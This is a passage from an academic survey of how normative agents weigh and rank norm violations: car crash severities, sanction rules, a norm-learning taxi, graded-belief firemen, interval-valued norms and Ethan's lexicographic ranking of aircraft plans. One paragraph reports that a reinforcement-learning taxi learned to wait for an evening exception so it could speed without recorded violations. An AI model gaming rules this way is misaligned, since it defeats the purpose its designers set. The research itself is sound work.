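Millan Blanquel also tries to base part of the severity on evidence about harm. The agent, written in Jason, drives a simulated car that can no longer avoid a collision and must swerve left, swerve right or carry on. It can score a direction by adding two numbers. One is a "crash severity" derived from US statistics on road deaths, which is 0.17 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.027 for sideswiping another vehicle and 0.012 for hitting a parked one. The other is a priority score for whatever the car cannot avoid, which is 0.4 for pedestrians, 0.3 for vehicles, 0.2 for animals and 0.1 for objects.

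The crash severity depends only on the type of collision, whereas a physical model of harm would start from speed, mass and angle of impact. The simulation already uses the car's speed and mass to calculate its motion. Millan Blanquel acknowledges that the agent assumes any collision with a pedestrian to be fatal, when in reality the outcome depends on speed and other factors. The severity values are also based on statistics, with a higher value for types of crash that have caused more deaths, so a common type can get a higher value than a rarer one that is more dangerous to the people in it.

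The thesis's table gives a head-on collision a severity of 0.010, slightly less than hitting a parked car, which is hard to believe. The simulation runs seem to have used 0.072 instead. In one scenario, swerving left into an oncoming lorry scores 0.372 and swerving right scores 0.35. With the table's value, swerving left would score 0.31, making it the less severe option.

The priority scores are really ranks. They are evenly spaced and add up to 1, but nothing supports the implication that hitting a pedestrian is exactly twice as bad as hitting an animal. Adding them to figures based on deaths therefore gives a total with no clear meaning. Millan Blanquel says that there is no established method for combining the two numbers, and tries multiplying them as well. In the utilitarian setting, this led to the same manoeuvres in every scenario. The agreement is reassuring only for those scenarios,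 because the two methods disagree elsewhere. Consider sideswiping a car and hitting an animal, using the thesis's own figures:

| Collision | Crash severity | Priority score | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideswiping a car | 0.027 | 0.3 | 0.327 | 0.0081 |
| Hitting an animal | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The car is the worse thing to hit if the agent adds, and the animal is worse if it multiplies.

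Millan Blanquel ran all five settings in four scenarios. In two of the scenarios, every setting chose the same manoeuvre. In the other two, the utilitarian and egoist cars drove on and hit a pedestrian, while the other three swerved into a vehicle. One of these scenarios had two passengers and one pedestrian. By the thesis's figures, hitting the pedestrian scores 0.57 (0.17 plus 0.4), and swerving right into a parked car scores 0.312. The utilitarian car hit the pedestrian anyway, because its program ignores the scores and protects the passengers whenever they outnumber the people outside. The runs show that each setting follows its programmed priorities, but they are weak evidence that the severity figures are sound, since a headcount could override them.

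#### Learning from sanctions

An agent might instead infer severity from the punishments it observes. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, give a clear picture of what such an agent would be observing. In their view, agents should be able to supervise one another and decide on sanctions themselves, without relying on a central authority. They therefore extend an existing language for norms so that the programmer writes each sanction as a rule of its own, separate from the norm. The ticket norm might look like this:

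```
norm ticket: atStation(P) & passenger(P)
   -> obligation(P, true, ticket(P), '10 minutes')
   if unfulfilled: fare(P).

sanction-rule fare(P): not emergency(P)
   -> sanction(P, fine(60)).
```

The norm gives a passenger ten minutes to get a ticket. If she fails, the program applies the sanction rule, which records that a fine is due unless she is in an emergency. Some agent or part of the environment still has to collect the fine. Because the norm and the sanction rule are separate, the same breach can lead to different sanctions in different circumstances, and several norms can share a sanction.

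Yan and colleagues apply the language to a laboratory plant that fills bottles with yogurt and milk. The main norm is to fill each bottle with the right liquid, to a level within a set tolerance. When a bottle is finished, the agent in charge of the filling station checks whether the level complies and how far it deviates. It also considers the "image" of the agent that controls the valve (an assessment based on past dealings with it), how often that agent has violated the norm, and how well earlier sanctions worked.

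The plant has five sanctions. The valve agent must adjust its estimate of the flow rate if its image falls below a threshold, and it must start a cleaning procedure after three violations in a row. The filling station's image can also fall, and after five violations in a row the station can lose future orders or have to wait for a manual repair. None of the listed conditions includes the size of the deviation, so a badly overfilled bottle seems to count for more than a slightly overfilled one only if it damages the agent's image more.

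Cleaning a clogged valve is a sanction in this system, but the valve agent does not obviously lose anything by it. An agent that estimated the severity of violations from these sanctions would learn mostly how persistent a fault has been and what tends to fix it. It would also treat unpunished wrongs as harmless. Yan and colleagues do not propose using sanctions this way. Their case study illustrates the design without measuring how well the plant performs, and they leave testing in the real plant to future work.

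#### Learning by trial and error

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* describes an agent that learns how to comply with norms. It is not a BDI agent. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually favours the actions that lead to more reward. Its example is a self-driving taxi, which learns as follows:

1. The taxi acts, and the program extracts facts from the resulting situation, such as that the taxi has stopped on the road.
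2. For each norm, the program combines arguments from models of the stakeholders, here a taxi company and the police. The company's model exempts taxis from the ban on stopping on the road, and the police model cancels that exemption if there is parking nearby.
3. If the norm still applies and the taxi has not complied, the program returns a violation signal of −1.
4. The taxi updates two separate estimates for the action it took: how much reward to expect from it, and how many violations.

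The taxi chooses an action by first keeping the options with the fewest expected violations and then taking the most rewarding of these. It estimates violations and reward separately, so a large reward cannot offset a violation. A more tolerant version also keeps options whose expected violations are within a set margin of the fewest.

The taxi trained for two million steps on a grid of 100 squares, with norms against speeding, driving on the pavement and stopping on the road. It learned to avoid violations and earned a reward of 77, close to the violation-free maximum of 79. On another map, the tolerant version drove across the pavement as a shortcut, accepting one violation for a higher reward, while the strict version did not. When a further variant removed the penalty for delaying a passenger's pickup, the taxi learned to wait until the evening, when an exception for late customers allowed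 it to drive fast. It committed no violations, though most people would probably say it was exploiting the exception.

The taxi does not learn how serious any violation is. In the basic version, every violation counts as −1, whether the taxi drives at 51 or 100 km/h in a 50 zone, and whether it stops briefly on the road or mounts the pavement. The police model includes an argument about exceeding the limit by 30 km/h or more, but such arguments affect only whether the norm applies. A designer can replace −1 with a different weight for each norm, or rank the norms, but must get the weights or ranking from another source.

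The pipeline also contains an algorithm that learns from data, but it extracts only the exceptions to norms. Records of behaviour can mislead even about which norms exist. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* raises this objection to a method by Scheutz and Little that infers obligations from what people do. For example, someone takes the lift to the tenth floor to avoid the stairs, not to obey a rule.

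A count of violations is a ratio scale, because it has a true zero and two violations are twice as many as one. But it measures only how many norms the taxi breaks, so a tolerance of one violation allows a grave one as well as a trivial one. The taxi's estimate is also an average over possible outcomes. An estimate of −1 can mean one certain violation or an even chance of two violations or none, so it does not distinguish how many norms the taxi will break from how likely it is to break them.

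## How sure the agent is that a norm applies

An agent can be unsure about a violation for four different reasons, and a commuter could run into all of them in one morning.

| Question | Why the commuter might not know |
|---|---|
| Is the norm in force? | A colleague says that the city has just made its trains free. |
| Does its activation condition hold now? | At her age she needs a ticket only at peak hours, and the station clock has stopped. |
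| Would the plan breach it? | Her two-hour ticket will run out on the way if the train is late. |
| Would a sanction follow? | Inspectors check one trip in twenty. |

A passenger who rides without a ticket does nothing wrong if the trains are free or it is off-peak. If the inspectors are elsewhere, she breaks the norm but isn't caught. An agent that stores only a "5% chance of trouble" can't tell whether it is probably doing nothing wrong or probably breaking the norm unobserved.

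Suppose she puts the chance that the norm is in force at 0.9, the chance that it is peak time at 0.8, the chance that her ticket will run out at 0.5, and the chance of an inspection at 0.05:

```
chance of a violation:  0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5         =  0.36
chance of a fine:       0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.05  =  0.018
```

An agent should use the 0.36 if it cares about the norm and the 0.018 if it cares only about money. The multiplication is correct as long as each figure is estimated assuming that the earlier answers were yes. For instance, the 0.5 has to be the chance that the ticket runs out on a peak-time train, which may be later than most.

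### Contexts that either hold or do not

Many systems avoid these numbers by treating applicability as yes or no. Ethan, the aircraft agent with ranked concerns, attaches a phase of flight to each concern, so a concern attached to taxiing applies only while the aircraft is taxiing. Ethan relies on an outside component to supply the ranking for each context. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues point out that nobody had explained how that component would work, and they try to fill that gap with their own system, Juno.

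Juno is a BDI agent that contains a separate ethical reasoner, HERA. HERA works from a model that lists the available actions, their consequences and, if the reasoner is utilitarian, a utility for each consequence. Juno adapts this model to the situation using context specifications. Each is a pair ⟨φ, f⟩, where φ is a guard formula that is true in the context and f is a function that updates the model.

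Dennis and colleagues introduce the idea with a system that saves energy by switching off lights. Having the lights off is always worth 1. Poor visibility costs 10 during the day and evening, when people need to see, and nothing at night. The system switches a light off if the total would be above zero:

| Guard | Lights off | Poor visibility that results | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
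| `day` | 1 | none, because of daylight | 1 | switch off |
| `evening` | 1 | −10 | −9 | leave on |
| `night` | 1 | 0 | 1 | switch off |

Juno keeps a default model. In every cycle it resets the current model to this default, then applies the update of each context whose guard is true. Several contexts can hold at once, so the programmer must make sure that contexts that could overlap never assign different values to the same thing. The order of the updates then doesn't matter. Dennis and colleagues leave open what an agent should do when contexts conflict.

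An update can also add goals and facts, which may matter more than a change in utilities. In one case study, noisy children are disturbing a parent, and Juno can quiet them by turning on a games console. One version of Juno uses a Kantian reasoner, which rejects using people merely as a means. This version turns on the console if the parent is wrapping presents, because the children benefit from that goal, but not if the parent wants to watch television. The utilitarian version turns it on in both contexts.

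The guards inherit the weakness of the closed-world assumption, since Juno counts a guard's basic propositions as false unless they are in its belief base. In another of the paper's examples, the default model gives 10 for being able to see and −1 for using electricity, and the night context reduces the 10 to 0. If the house fails to register nightfall, it applies the default and gains 9 by switching on the lights at three in the morning. A working clock solves that problem. Yes-or-no guards seem adequate for such conditions, but they are poorly suited to a norm that starts to apply when a situation becomes "too risky".

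### Graded attitudes and bridge rules

That is the condition in the norm that Criado and colleagues use to illustrate n-BDI: a fireman must abort a rescue once it becomes too risky. Their architecture extends a graded version of the BDI model, which Casali, Godo and Sierra (2009) describe in *g-BDI* and in which beliefs, desires and intentions all carry a number from 0 to 1. The fireman, who is inside a burning building, starts with these:

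| Attitude | Content | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | This rescue is risky | 0.5 |
| Belief | Leaving now will save his own life | 0.5 |
| Belief | Staying will save one more victim | 0.25 |
| Belief | He is on duty as a fireman | 1 |
| Desire | To stay alive | 1 |
| Desire | To keep the victims alive | 1 |
| Intention | To carry on with the rescue | 1 |

The chance of saving another victim is low because the nearest one is some way off.

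The agent keeps its beliefs, desires and intentions in separate stores, each with its own logic. Criado and colleagues add a store for the norms in force and another for norm *instances*, which bind a particular agent in a particular situation. (They call each store a "context", which is unrelated to Juno's contexts.) Bridge rules connect the stores. Each rule has the form "if these formulas hold in these stores, add that formula to this one". In each cycle, one group of bridge rules updates the agent's beliefs and norms, another turns the norms the agent is willing to follow into desires, and the last selects an intention and an action. Criado Pacheco implements the architecture with Jason in *Using Norms To Control Open Multi-Agent Systems*.

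### From three opinions to one norm

An n-BDI agent learns about norms from messages that experts send it. For the fireman, these experts might be his instructor, station chief and brigade leader. Each message states a norm and its *salience*, which is roughly how important and active the norm is in the group. The agent ignores messages whose validity falls below a threshold, for example because they came over an insecure channel.

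The three experts give the norm about aborting rescues a salience of 0.75, 0.2 and 0.8. The agent trusts an expert less the further that expert's opinion lies from the others', and then takes a weighted average:

```
reliability = 1 − average distance from the other opinions

expert 1 (0.75):  1 − (0.55 + 0.05)/2  =  0.7
expert 2 (0.20):  1 − (0.55 + 0.60)/2  =  0.425
expert 3 (0.80):  1 − (0.05 + 0.60)/2  =  0.675

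sum of opinion × reliability:  0.525 + 0.085 + 0.54  =  1.15
sum of reliabilities:          1.8
salience:                      1.15 / 1.8  =  0.64
```

A plain average would have been 0.58, so the method only slightly reduces the influence of the second expert.

The figure of 0.64 measures the norm's importance, not the probability that it is in force. Only a salience of 0 indicates both, because an expert reports a repeal by sending 0. This makes repeals hard to notice, since the method meant to protect the agent from eccentric experts also discounts an expert who is the first to hear of a repeal. Suppose all three experts have been reporting 0.8 when the fire service abolishes the norm, and only one of them hears about it and reports 0. The agent gives that expert a reliability of 0.2 and each of the others 0.6, so the salience falls only from 0.8 to 0.69.

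An earlier version of the architecture defined the number even more loosely. In *Towards a Normative BDI Architecture for Norm Compliance*, Criado, Argente and colleagues allow it to be the reputation of whoever reported the norm, the degree to which others accept the norm, or the expected utility of following it. The agent uses the same formulas whichever meaning the designer chooses.

### From a norm to a norm instance

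The norm binds the fireman only if the rescue is risky and he is acting as a fireman. The bridge rule for activation multiplies the norm's salience by the degrees of these two beliefs to give the *relevance* of the new instance:

```
relevance = salience × belief in activation × belief in role
          = 0.64 × 0.5 × 1  =  0.32
```

The product has a clear advantage over the average used in the earlier version, because it is low whenever any of its factors is low. In the earlier version, the agent's confidence that a norm is active was by default the mean of three numbers: how sure it is that the condition holds, how sure it is that the norm has not expired, and the norm's own degree. If a fireman sees almost no danger (0.01) but is certain that the fire is still burning (1), and the norm's degree is 0.64, the average is (0.01 + 1 + 0.64)/3 = 0.55. A norm about risky rescues then scores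 above half in a safe rescue, whereas the product is less than 0.01.

On the other hand, the product doesn't show why a norm's relevance is low. A norm of salience 1 whose condition holds with probability 0.32 gets the same relevance as a norm of salience 0.32 whose condition certainly holds. The agent should treat them differently, because a closer look at the fire might show that the first norm, a vital one, applies, whereas the agent already knows that the second does.

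To account for a norm's expiry, the agent subtracts its degree of belief that the fire is out from the norm's relevance, stopping at zero. A fireman who is 0.2 sure that the fire is out therefore reduces the relevance from 0.32 to 0.12. If he is 0.4 sure, the relevance falls to zero and he drops the norm, although he still thinks the building is probably burning. Multiplying 0.32 by the remaining 0.6 would have left 0.19. Criado and colleagues present subtraction as one simple option among several, but it seems wrong for a norm that protects lives.

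### The decision to comply

The agent then compares what it expects from obeying the norm with what it expects from violating it. It lists the consequences of each course, multiplies the desirability of every consequence by its probability, and divides the sum by the total of the probabilities. The difference between the two results is its *willingness* to comply. The fireman has no desire for or against aborting as such, so that consequence is certain but worth 0:

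```
if he aborts:     (1×0 + 0.5×1)  / (1 + 0.5)   =  0.33
if he continues:  (1×0 + 0.25×1) / (1 + 0.25)  =  0.20
willingness to comply:  0.33 − 0.20            =  0.13
```

If the agent's willingness is above a threshold, here 0.05, it forms a new desire to do what the norm requires. The strength of that desire is relevance times willingness, or 0.32 × 0.13 = 0.04. (The paper prints 0.01 in place of 0.13, but its result is right.) The fireman drops his intention to continue and leaves the building.

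Dividing by the total of the probabilities makes the score an average, so adding a small benefit to an action can lower its score. Suppose that leaving would also certainly save some equipment, which the fireman values at 0.1. His score for aborting becomes (0 + 0.5 + 0.1)/(1 + 0.5 + 1) = 0.24, and his willingness falls to 0.04, below the threshold, so he now stays in the fire. A plain sum of probability times desirability would not have this defect.

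The other oddity is that relevance, 0.32 here, affects only the strength of the resulting desire, because the test compares only willingness with the threshold. A fireman who found the rescue barely risky, at 0.01, would pass the same test and acquire a desire of about 0.001. Whether he then left would depend on how desires compete to become intentions. In the worked example, a desire of 0.04 is enough to displace an intention of strength 1, so it is unclear how weak a desire would have to be before he carried on. Grading the norm may therefore have little influence on whether he obeys it.

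N-BDI mostly leaves out the other two uncertainties. It gives the direct result of complying or violating a probability of 1, so an agent doesn't consider that a plan meant to comply with a norm might fail to do so. By default, it also treats sanctions and rewards as certain, although Criado and colleagues say that an agent able to estimate the chance of punishment may use its estimate. The fireman's norm carries no sanction, so this default doesn't affect him. Under the same default, a commuter agent would expect a fine on every trip without a ticket, even if inspectors checked only one trip in twenty.

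### The fire-rescue experiments

Criado and colleagues tested the design in a simulated building, a square grid between 3 and 10 cells wide with one door and a random scattering of victims. A fire starts somewhere, and another cell catches fire at every step. The fireman carries victims to the door one at a time and dies if the flames cut off every path out. They compared five firemen:

- The **non-normative** fireman ignores the norm and keeps going until he has rescued everyone he can reach or dies.
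- The **norm-constrained** fireman leaves as soon as the share of neighbouring cells on fire exceeds 0.31.
- The **empathetic**, **coward** and **brave** firemen use n-BDI. The empathetic one values his own life and the victims' equally, at 1. The coward values the victims' lives at 0.5, and the brave one values his own at 0.5.

The n-BDI firemen measure risk in the same way as the norm-constrained firemen. They use the distance to the door to estimate their chance of getting out, and the distance to a victim to estimate their chance of saving that victim. If they are already carrying someone, they set the chance of saving that person to 1. Criado and colleagues chose the cut-off of 0.31 and a compliance threshold of 0.08 because these gave the best results in trial runs. They then ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of grid size, door size and number of victims.

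| Fireman | Victims rescued | Fireman survives | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-normative | 99.96% | 22.49% | 22.48% |
| Norm-constrained | 80.95% | 79.16% | 63.14% |
| Empathetic n-BDI | 87.83% | 76.80% | 66.76% |
| Coward n-BDI | 84.22% | 79.80% | 66.17% |
| Brave n-BDI | 99.87% | 36.46% | 36.41% |

"Success" is the product of the other two columns. Criado and colleagues measured rescues against the average number that the non-normative fireman manages, so he scores about 100% by construction. His 99.96% does not mean that he saves nearly everyone.

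The coward is the most persuasive case for n-BDI. He survives about as often as the norm-constrained fireman and rescues more victims, so his advantage doesn't depend on how we weigh one life against another. The gain is small, however. The empathetic fireman's success is 5.73% higher in relative terms, or less than four percentage points. Criado and colleagues expect a wider gap with several firemen, but they tested only one at a time.

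It is also doubtful that graded norms produced the gain. The n-BDI firemen consider how far away the door and the victims are, and whether they are carrying someone, while the norm-constrained fireman looks only at the neighbouring flames. Any rule that used the extra information might do as well, including a yes-or-no rule such as "leave if the door is far away and you are carrying nobody". The experiment should have included such a rule for comparison. It also did not vary the parts of the design that deal with doubt about the norm itself. Salience stayed at 0.64 throughout, and every fireman was certain of his role and always saw correctly which neighbouring cells were on fire.

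### Probabilities or degrees of truth

The fireman's risk figure has two meanings. In the simulation, it is the share of neighbouring cells on fire, which he knows exactly. In the worked example, Criado and colleagues describe his risk figure of 0.5 as a 50% probability that the rescue is risky.

In *Fuzzy Logic and Probability*, Hájek, Godo and Esteva (2013) explain why a degree of truth is different from a probability. A degree of truth measures how true a vague statement is, and it can be partial even when all the facts are known. A probability measures how strongly someone believes a statement that is either true or false. With half the cells around him on fire, "this is risky" may be half true, and looking again won't change that. If his view is blocked and the floor is either sound or about to collapse, the 0.5 is a probability, and he has good reason to check.

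Casali and colleagues describe a probabilistic version of the logic beneath n-BDI. In it, the degree of a belief is the degree of truth of the statement "this is probable", which they set equal to the probability. The rescue itself is then either risky or not. This is consistent, but someone has to define what counts as risky, and Criado and colleagues give the ambiguity of that word as a reason for grading the belief. The degrees of desires and intentions measure preference and the balance of cost and benefit, not probability.

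The distinction affects how an agent may combine the numbers. Fuzzy logic can work out the truth of "p and q" from the truth of p and the truth of q alone. Probability theory can't, because the answer depends on how often p and q occur together. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that 0.64 really were the probability that the norm is in force. The probability that it is in force *and* the rescue is risky could then be anything from 0.14 to 0.5:

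| How the two go together | Probability of both |
|---|---|
| As often as possible | min(0.64, 0.5) = 0.5 |
| Independently | 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.32 |
| As rarely as possible | 0.64 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.14 |

The highest and lowest values are those that the two versions of "and" in n-BDI's underlying fuzzy logic would return. The product is neither, so it needs a separate justification. Criado and colleagues justify it by treating a norm's importance and its activation as independent, because thinking a norm important does not imply that its activation condition holds.

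That is true, but independence also requires that learning the norm is in force does not change the probability that the rescue is risky. Criado and colleagues remark that a fire-rescue norm may become more important in summer, and fires are probably more dangerous then too. In an extreme case, half of all rescues might be risky with the norm in force, and the other half safe without it. Each probability would then be 0.5, and so would the probability of both, but the product would be 0.25. As in the commuter's calculation, the agent should multiply by the probability that the rescue is risky *given* that the norm is in force.

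Since 0.64 measures importance, the product makes more sense as a weight, the norm's importance multiplied by the chance that it applies. This reading doesn't require independence, but it does require importance to be on a scale that permits multiplication. In the last step, Criado and colleagues again appeal to independence to multiply relevance by willingness. That product also makes more sense as a weight, with the same requirement for its scale, because willingness is a difference between two averages of desirability and can be negative, so it can't be a probability.

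### Intervals that leave room for ignorance

An agent that assigns a probability of 0.5 to a norm applying may have watched hundreds of similar cases and found that the norm applied in half of them, or it may know nothing and have chosen the midpoint. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, separate these cases by giving each norm an interval [α, β] instead of a single number. Their work is about robots in general, but a BDI agent could store norms in the same form.

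The intervals come from Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of combining evidence that allows some of it to support neither side. The lower end, α, is the support for the norm, and the upper end, β, is 1 minus the support against it. If 0.3 of the evidence suggests that a library forbids talking, 0.4 suggests that it doesn't, and the remaining 0.3 is uninformative, the interval is [0.3, 0.6]. The centre is the best estimate, and a narrower interval means more evidence.

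| Norm | Interval | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| In the library, one must be quiet | [0.9, 1] | strong evidence that the norm applies |
| In the library, one must talk | [0, 0.3] | fairly strong evidence that it does not |
| In the library, one must not talk | [0.3, 0.6] | little evidence either way |
| Any norm on which the agent has no evidence | [0, 1] | complete ignorance |
| Any norm known to apply half the time | [0.5, 0.5] | even odds |

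The last two rows have the same centre, so an agent that used a single number would treat them alike. If the fireman's belief about risk were [0.5, 0.5], n-BDI's formula would give a relevance of 0.32. If it were [0, 1], the relevance could be anything from 0 to 0.64, and he would have good reason to look around before deciding. Sarathy and colleagues do not specify how an agent should act on an interval. A cautious designer might use the upper end for prohibitions and the lower end for permissions, so that the agent assumes a prohibition applies until it has evidence otherwise.

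An agent starts each interval at [0, 1] and blends in one observation at a time. Suppose the question is whether people may talk, and each new answer has a weight of one tenth. A "yes" moves the interval to [0.1, 1], a second "yes" to [0.19, 1], and a "no" after that to [0.17, 0.9]. Every answer narrows the interval, and answers that agree move it toward one end.

Sarathy and colleagues used answers from a survey in which 100 people first looked at pictures of everyday scenes and listed what one may, should or must not do there. Another 360 people then judged 14 actions for a scene, seven of them taken from the lists for other scenes. The norms depended heavily on the place. Of the actions that people most often listed as required across eight scenes, 95% came up for only one scene.

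The survey answers on what is permitted then served as observations for two simulated agents walking from a library into a boardroom. Agent 1 always knew which room it was in. Agent 2 was unsure near the doorway and counted what it saw there towards both rooms. In the survey, 42% of people said that talking was permitted in the library, and everyone said it was permitted in the boardroom.

| Norm | Survey | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
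|---|---|---|---|
| Talking is permitted in the library | 0.42 | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
| Talking is permitted in the boardroom | 1.0 | [0.62, 1.0] | [0.69, 0.91] |
| Using computers is permitted in the boardroom | no data | [0, 1] | [0.13, 0.99] |

Agent 1's intervals contain the survey figures, and it correctly represents its complete ignorance about computers in the boardroom. Agent 2 collected more observations for each room, so its intervals for talking are narrower, but both are wrong because some of the observations came from the wrong room. The width of an interval therefore indicates how much evidence an agent has used, but not whether the evidence was relevant. These single runs illustrate the problem but do not show how often it would occur.

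With enough answers, the agent's interval will narrow around 0.42, giving it an almost exact estimate of the proportion of people who think talking is allowed. More answers still won't settle whether talking is allowed, because the people the agent is learning from disagree. For a social norm there may be no further fact to discover, and the designer has to decide how much agreement is enough.

An interval is only as informative as the evidence behind it. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) uses intervals for norms that people state outright, such as one about eating on a bus, and notes that this testimony is so unambiguous that the method comes close to ordinary probability. In *What am I allowed to do here?* (2020), a humanoid robot called Pepper asks a person whether something is allowed and records a new norm as [1, 1] if the answer is yes and [0, 0] if it is no. Later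 answers can change the interval, but the first answer already makes the robot as certain as the format allows.

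## Choosing a plan when violations are only ranked

An agent may know which norms apply and still have to choose among plans that each violate at least one. At minimum, the designer can rank violations by severity, specifying for example that hitting a person is worse than breaking a runway light, but not how much worse. Two BDI systems choose plans using this kind of ranking. Ethan, a language for agents that control unmanned aircraft, ranks ethical concerns, and N-2APL ranks sanctions alongside the agent's own goals. Both use lexicographic rules, under which no amount of a lesser consideration outweighs a greater one, and lesser considerations count only when the greater ones are tied.

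### When Ethan considers ethics

Ethan is a modified version of Gwendolen. Dennis and colleagues assume that the plans in the aircraft's ordinary library are ethical, because those plans have already passed formal verification against the Rules of the Air, the regulations that pilots follow. The agent therefore turns to ethics only when the ordinary plans run out. Dennis (2023), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, describes this as ethical reasoning "as a fall back". The changed reasoning cycle works like this:

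1. The agent looks for an applicable plan in the usual way, but skips any plan that it has already tried for the current goal.
2. If no plan is left, it sends an outside planner the goal and a list of the concerns that matter in the current phase of flight.
3. The planner returns new plans, each labelled with the concerns that it risks violating.
4. The agent adds these plans to its library and adopts the most ethical one.
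5. If that plan fails, the agent skips it from then on and adopts the next most ethical.

The planner receives the concerns but not their ranks. Dennis and colleagues considered sending it the full ranking and having it return only the best plan, but that would reveal the agent's ethical policy to another system, which a designer may not want. In the prototype, the planner is a stand-in with fixed answers for each scenario, so a programmer wrote the labels by hand.

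Plans from the ordinary library have no labels, so if the Rules of the Air call for a right turn and a glider is on the right, the ethical part of the agent will not block the turn. The agent detects that a situation is unusual only when its ordinary plans stop working.

### The rule for comparing plans

To compare two plans, the agent counts how many concerns each one violates at each rank. It starts at the gravest rank and works down until the counts differ. The plan with fewer violations at that rank is the more ethical, and if the counts never differ, the plans are equally ethical. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, use the same rule in a C program that chooses between actions. If V_r(a) is the number of violations that plan a commits at rank r, the rule is:

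```
r = the highest rank at which V_r(a) and V_r(b) differ
a is better than b  if  V_r(a) < V_r(b)
```

Dennis and colleagues' own definition is longer and appears to contain a slip. They intend plan 1 to be more ethical than plan 2 in either of two cases:

- Plan 2 violates a concern graver than every concern that plan 1 violates.
- Plan 1 has fewer violations than plan 2 at some rank, and the two plans match at every graver rank.

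As printed, the first clause compares plan 2 with itself. It requires plan 2 to violate a concern graver than every concern plan 2 violates, which is impossible. The error is harmless because the second clause also covers the cases the first was meant to cover, as long as having no violations at a rank counts as having fewer.

The rule requires every concern to have a place in the order. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) restates the 2016 Ethan article's definition of an ethical policy as a finite set of principles with a total order that allows ties. For any two principles, then, either one is graver than the other or they are equally grave.

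With this rule, nobody has to write exceptions. In Drechsler and Plump's example, an attacker asks where someone is. Telling the truth endangers a life (priority 100), while lying only violates truthfulness (priority 50), so the program lies. Neither principle mentions the other, and the program still records the lie as a violation. The choice is also easy to explain. Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022) point out in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* that when a lexicographic rule prefers one plan to another, the preference is always due to a single value or set of values.

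### Three emergencies in the air

Dennis and colleagues apply the rule to three scenarios. For each plan, the table lists the ranks of the concerns it risks violating, starting with the most serious. The best plan is at the top of each group.

| Scenario | Plan | Ranks at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Brake failure | Turn left | 2, 1 |
| | Turn right | 3, 1 |
| | Continue straight on | 4 |
| Intruder aircraft | Turn left | 2 |
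| | Return to base | 4 |
| | Make an emergency landing | 4, 3, 2 |
| Low fuel | Land on an empty public road | 4, 2 |
| | Land in a field with power lines | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| | Land in a field with people | 5, 2 |

Written this way, the plans sort like words in a dictionary: "4" comes before "4, 3, 2", which would come before "5, 2".

When the brakes fail, the three routes already differ in the rank of their worst violation, and the aircraft turns left. The printed program for this scenario reverses the ranks, probably by mistake, since the program for the intruder scenario numbers them as the text does.

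In the second scenario, the aircraft is cruising when another appears head-on. The Rules of the Air require it to turn right. It does, but the intruder stays on a collision course. The agent has now used its only ordinary plan, so it gets more from the planner and turns left, which breaks only the turn-right rule (rank 2). The intruder matches this turn too. The two remaining plans are to return to base or make an emergency landing. Both risk hitting an aircraft (rank 4), but the landing also risks hitting something on the ground (rank 3) and breaks a rule against flying below 500 feet (rank 2). The agent therefore returns to base, and this works.

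The planner labelled the left turn as only a breach of the rules, even though the intruder had just failed to get out of the way. A planner that learned from this first failure might have added the risk of a collision. The left turn would then have had ranks "4, 2", and the agent would have returned to base straight away. In 2016, Dennis and colleagues said that the agent picks the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". That qualification matters here because the agent accepts the planner's labels as true.

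In the third scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and can't find a safe place to land. The risk to people (5) makes one field the worst choice. The other field and the road both put critical infrastructure at risk (4), but in the field the aircraft could also hit objects on the ground (3), so it lands on the road. This result depends on how finely the designer divides the concerns. In a version Dennis and Fisher describe that uses only the four general concerns, the power lines and the road each put only property at risk, so the rule ranks them equally.

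### Giving the goal a place in the ranking

Ethan compares plans only with each other and does not check whether the goal is worth the violation. If the field with people is the only option left, the aircraft lands there. That is defensible for an aircraft that has to land somewhere, but not for a robot that could abandon a delivery.

Grandi and colleagues solve this by treating the agent's goals as one more level in the ranking. Their example is a hospital robot that delivers blood and finds people in its way. It can ask them to move, which takes time, or sound a horn, which annoys them and is dangerous near an operating theatre. Its values, in order of priority, are never to do anything dangerous and never to annoy anyone. Its goal is to reach its destination, preferably without delay.

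| Place of the goals | Far from the theatre | Near the theatre |
|---|---|---|
| Third, below both values | Asks and waits | Asks and waits |
| Second, above not annoying people | Sounds the horn | Asks and waits |

A designer could use the second row for urgent deliveries. Putting the goals first would make the robot sound its horn even beside the theatre, so Grandi and colleagues recommend ruling out that setting.

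They also offer an alternative to counting, in which a plan wins at a given level only if it satisfies every value that the other plan satisfies and at least one more. Suppose one plan breaks the turn-right rule and another breaks the 500-foot rule and a third rule of the same rank. The first plan wins under counting, but the alternative leaves the two unranked because each follows a rule that the other breaks. The alternative is more cautious if the designer doubts that violations of the same rank are interchangeable, but it leaves the agent without an answer more often.

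### Duties and goals on one timetable

N-2APL also ranks goals and norms together, giving each obligation the priority of its sanction, but its agents have to decide how to spend limited time. A programmer who ranks all sanctions above the agent's own goals gets the "social" agent of the BOID architecture, and the reverse order gives the "selfish" one.

Alechina and colleagues distinguish plans that need the agent's undivided attention, which they call atomic, from plans that can run alongside others. Reviewing a paper is atomic, but eating a sandwich and taking a train are not, so the agent can do both while it reviews. The programmer also states how long each plan takes. A set of plans is *feasible* if it meets three conditions:

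1. Every plan can finish by its deadline, given when it starts or resumes and how much of it is left.
2. No two atomic plans overlap.
3. No atomic plan interrupts another that is already running.

The agent builds its schedule by going through its plans from the highest priority to the lowest. It rejects a plan that would break a prohibition of higher priority than the plan's goal. It accepts a non-atomic plan if starting it now would let it finish in time. It inserts an atomic plan among those already accepted, in order of deadline, and keeps it only if all of them can still finish in time.

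Suppose that it is 9:00 and a reviewer has five plans, all atomic except the last:

| Plan, by priority | Takes | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
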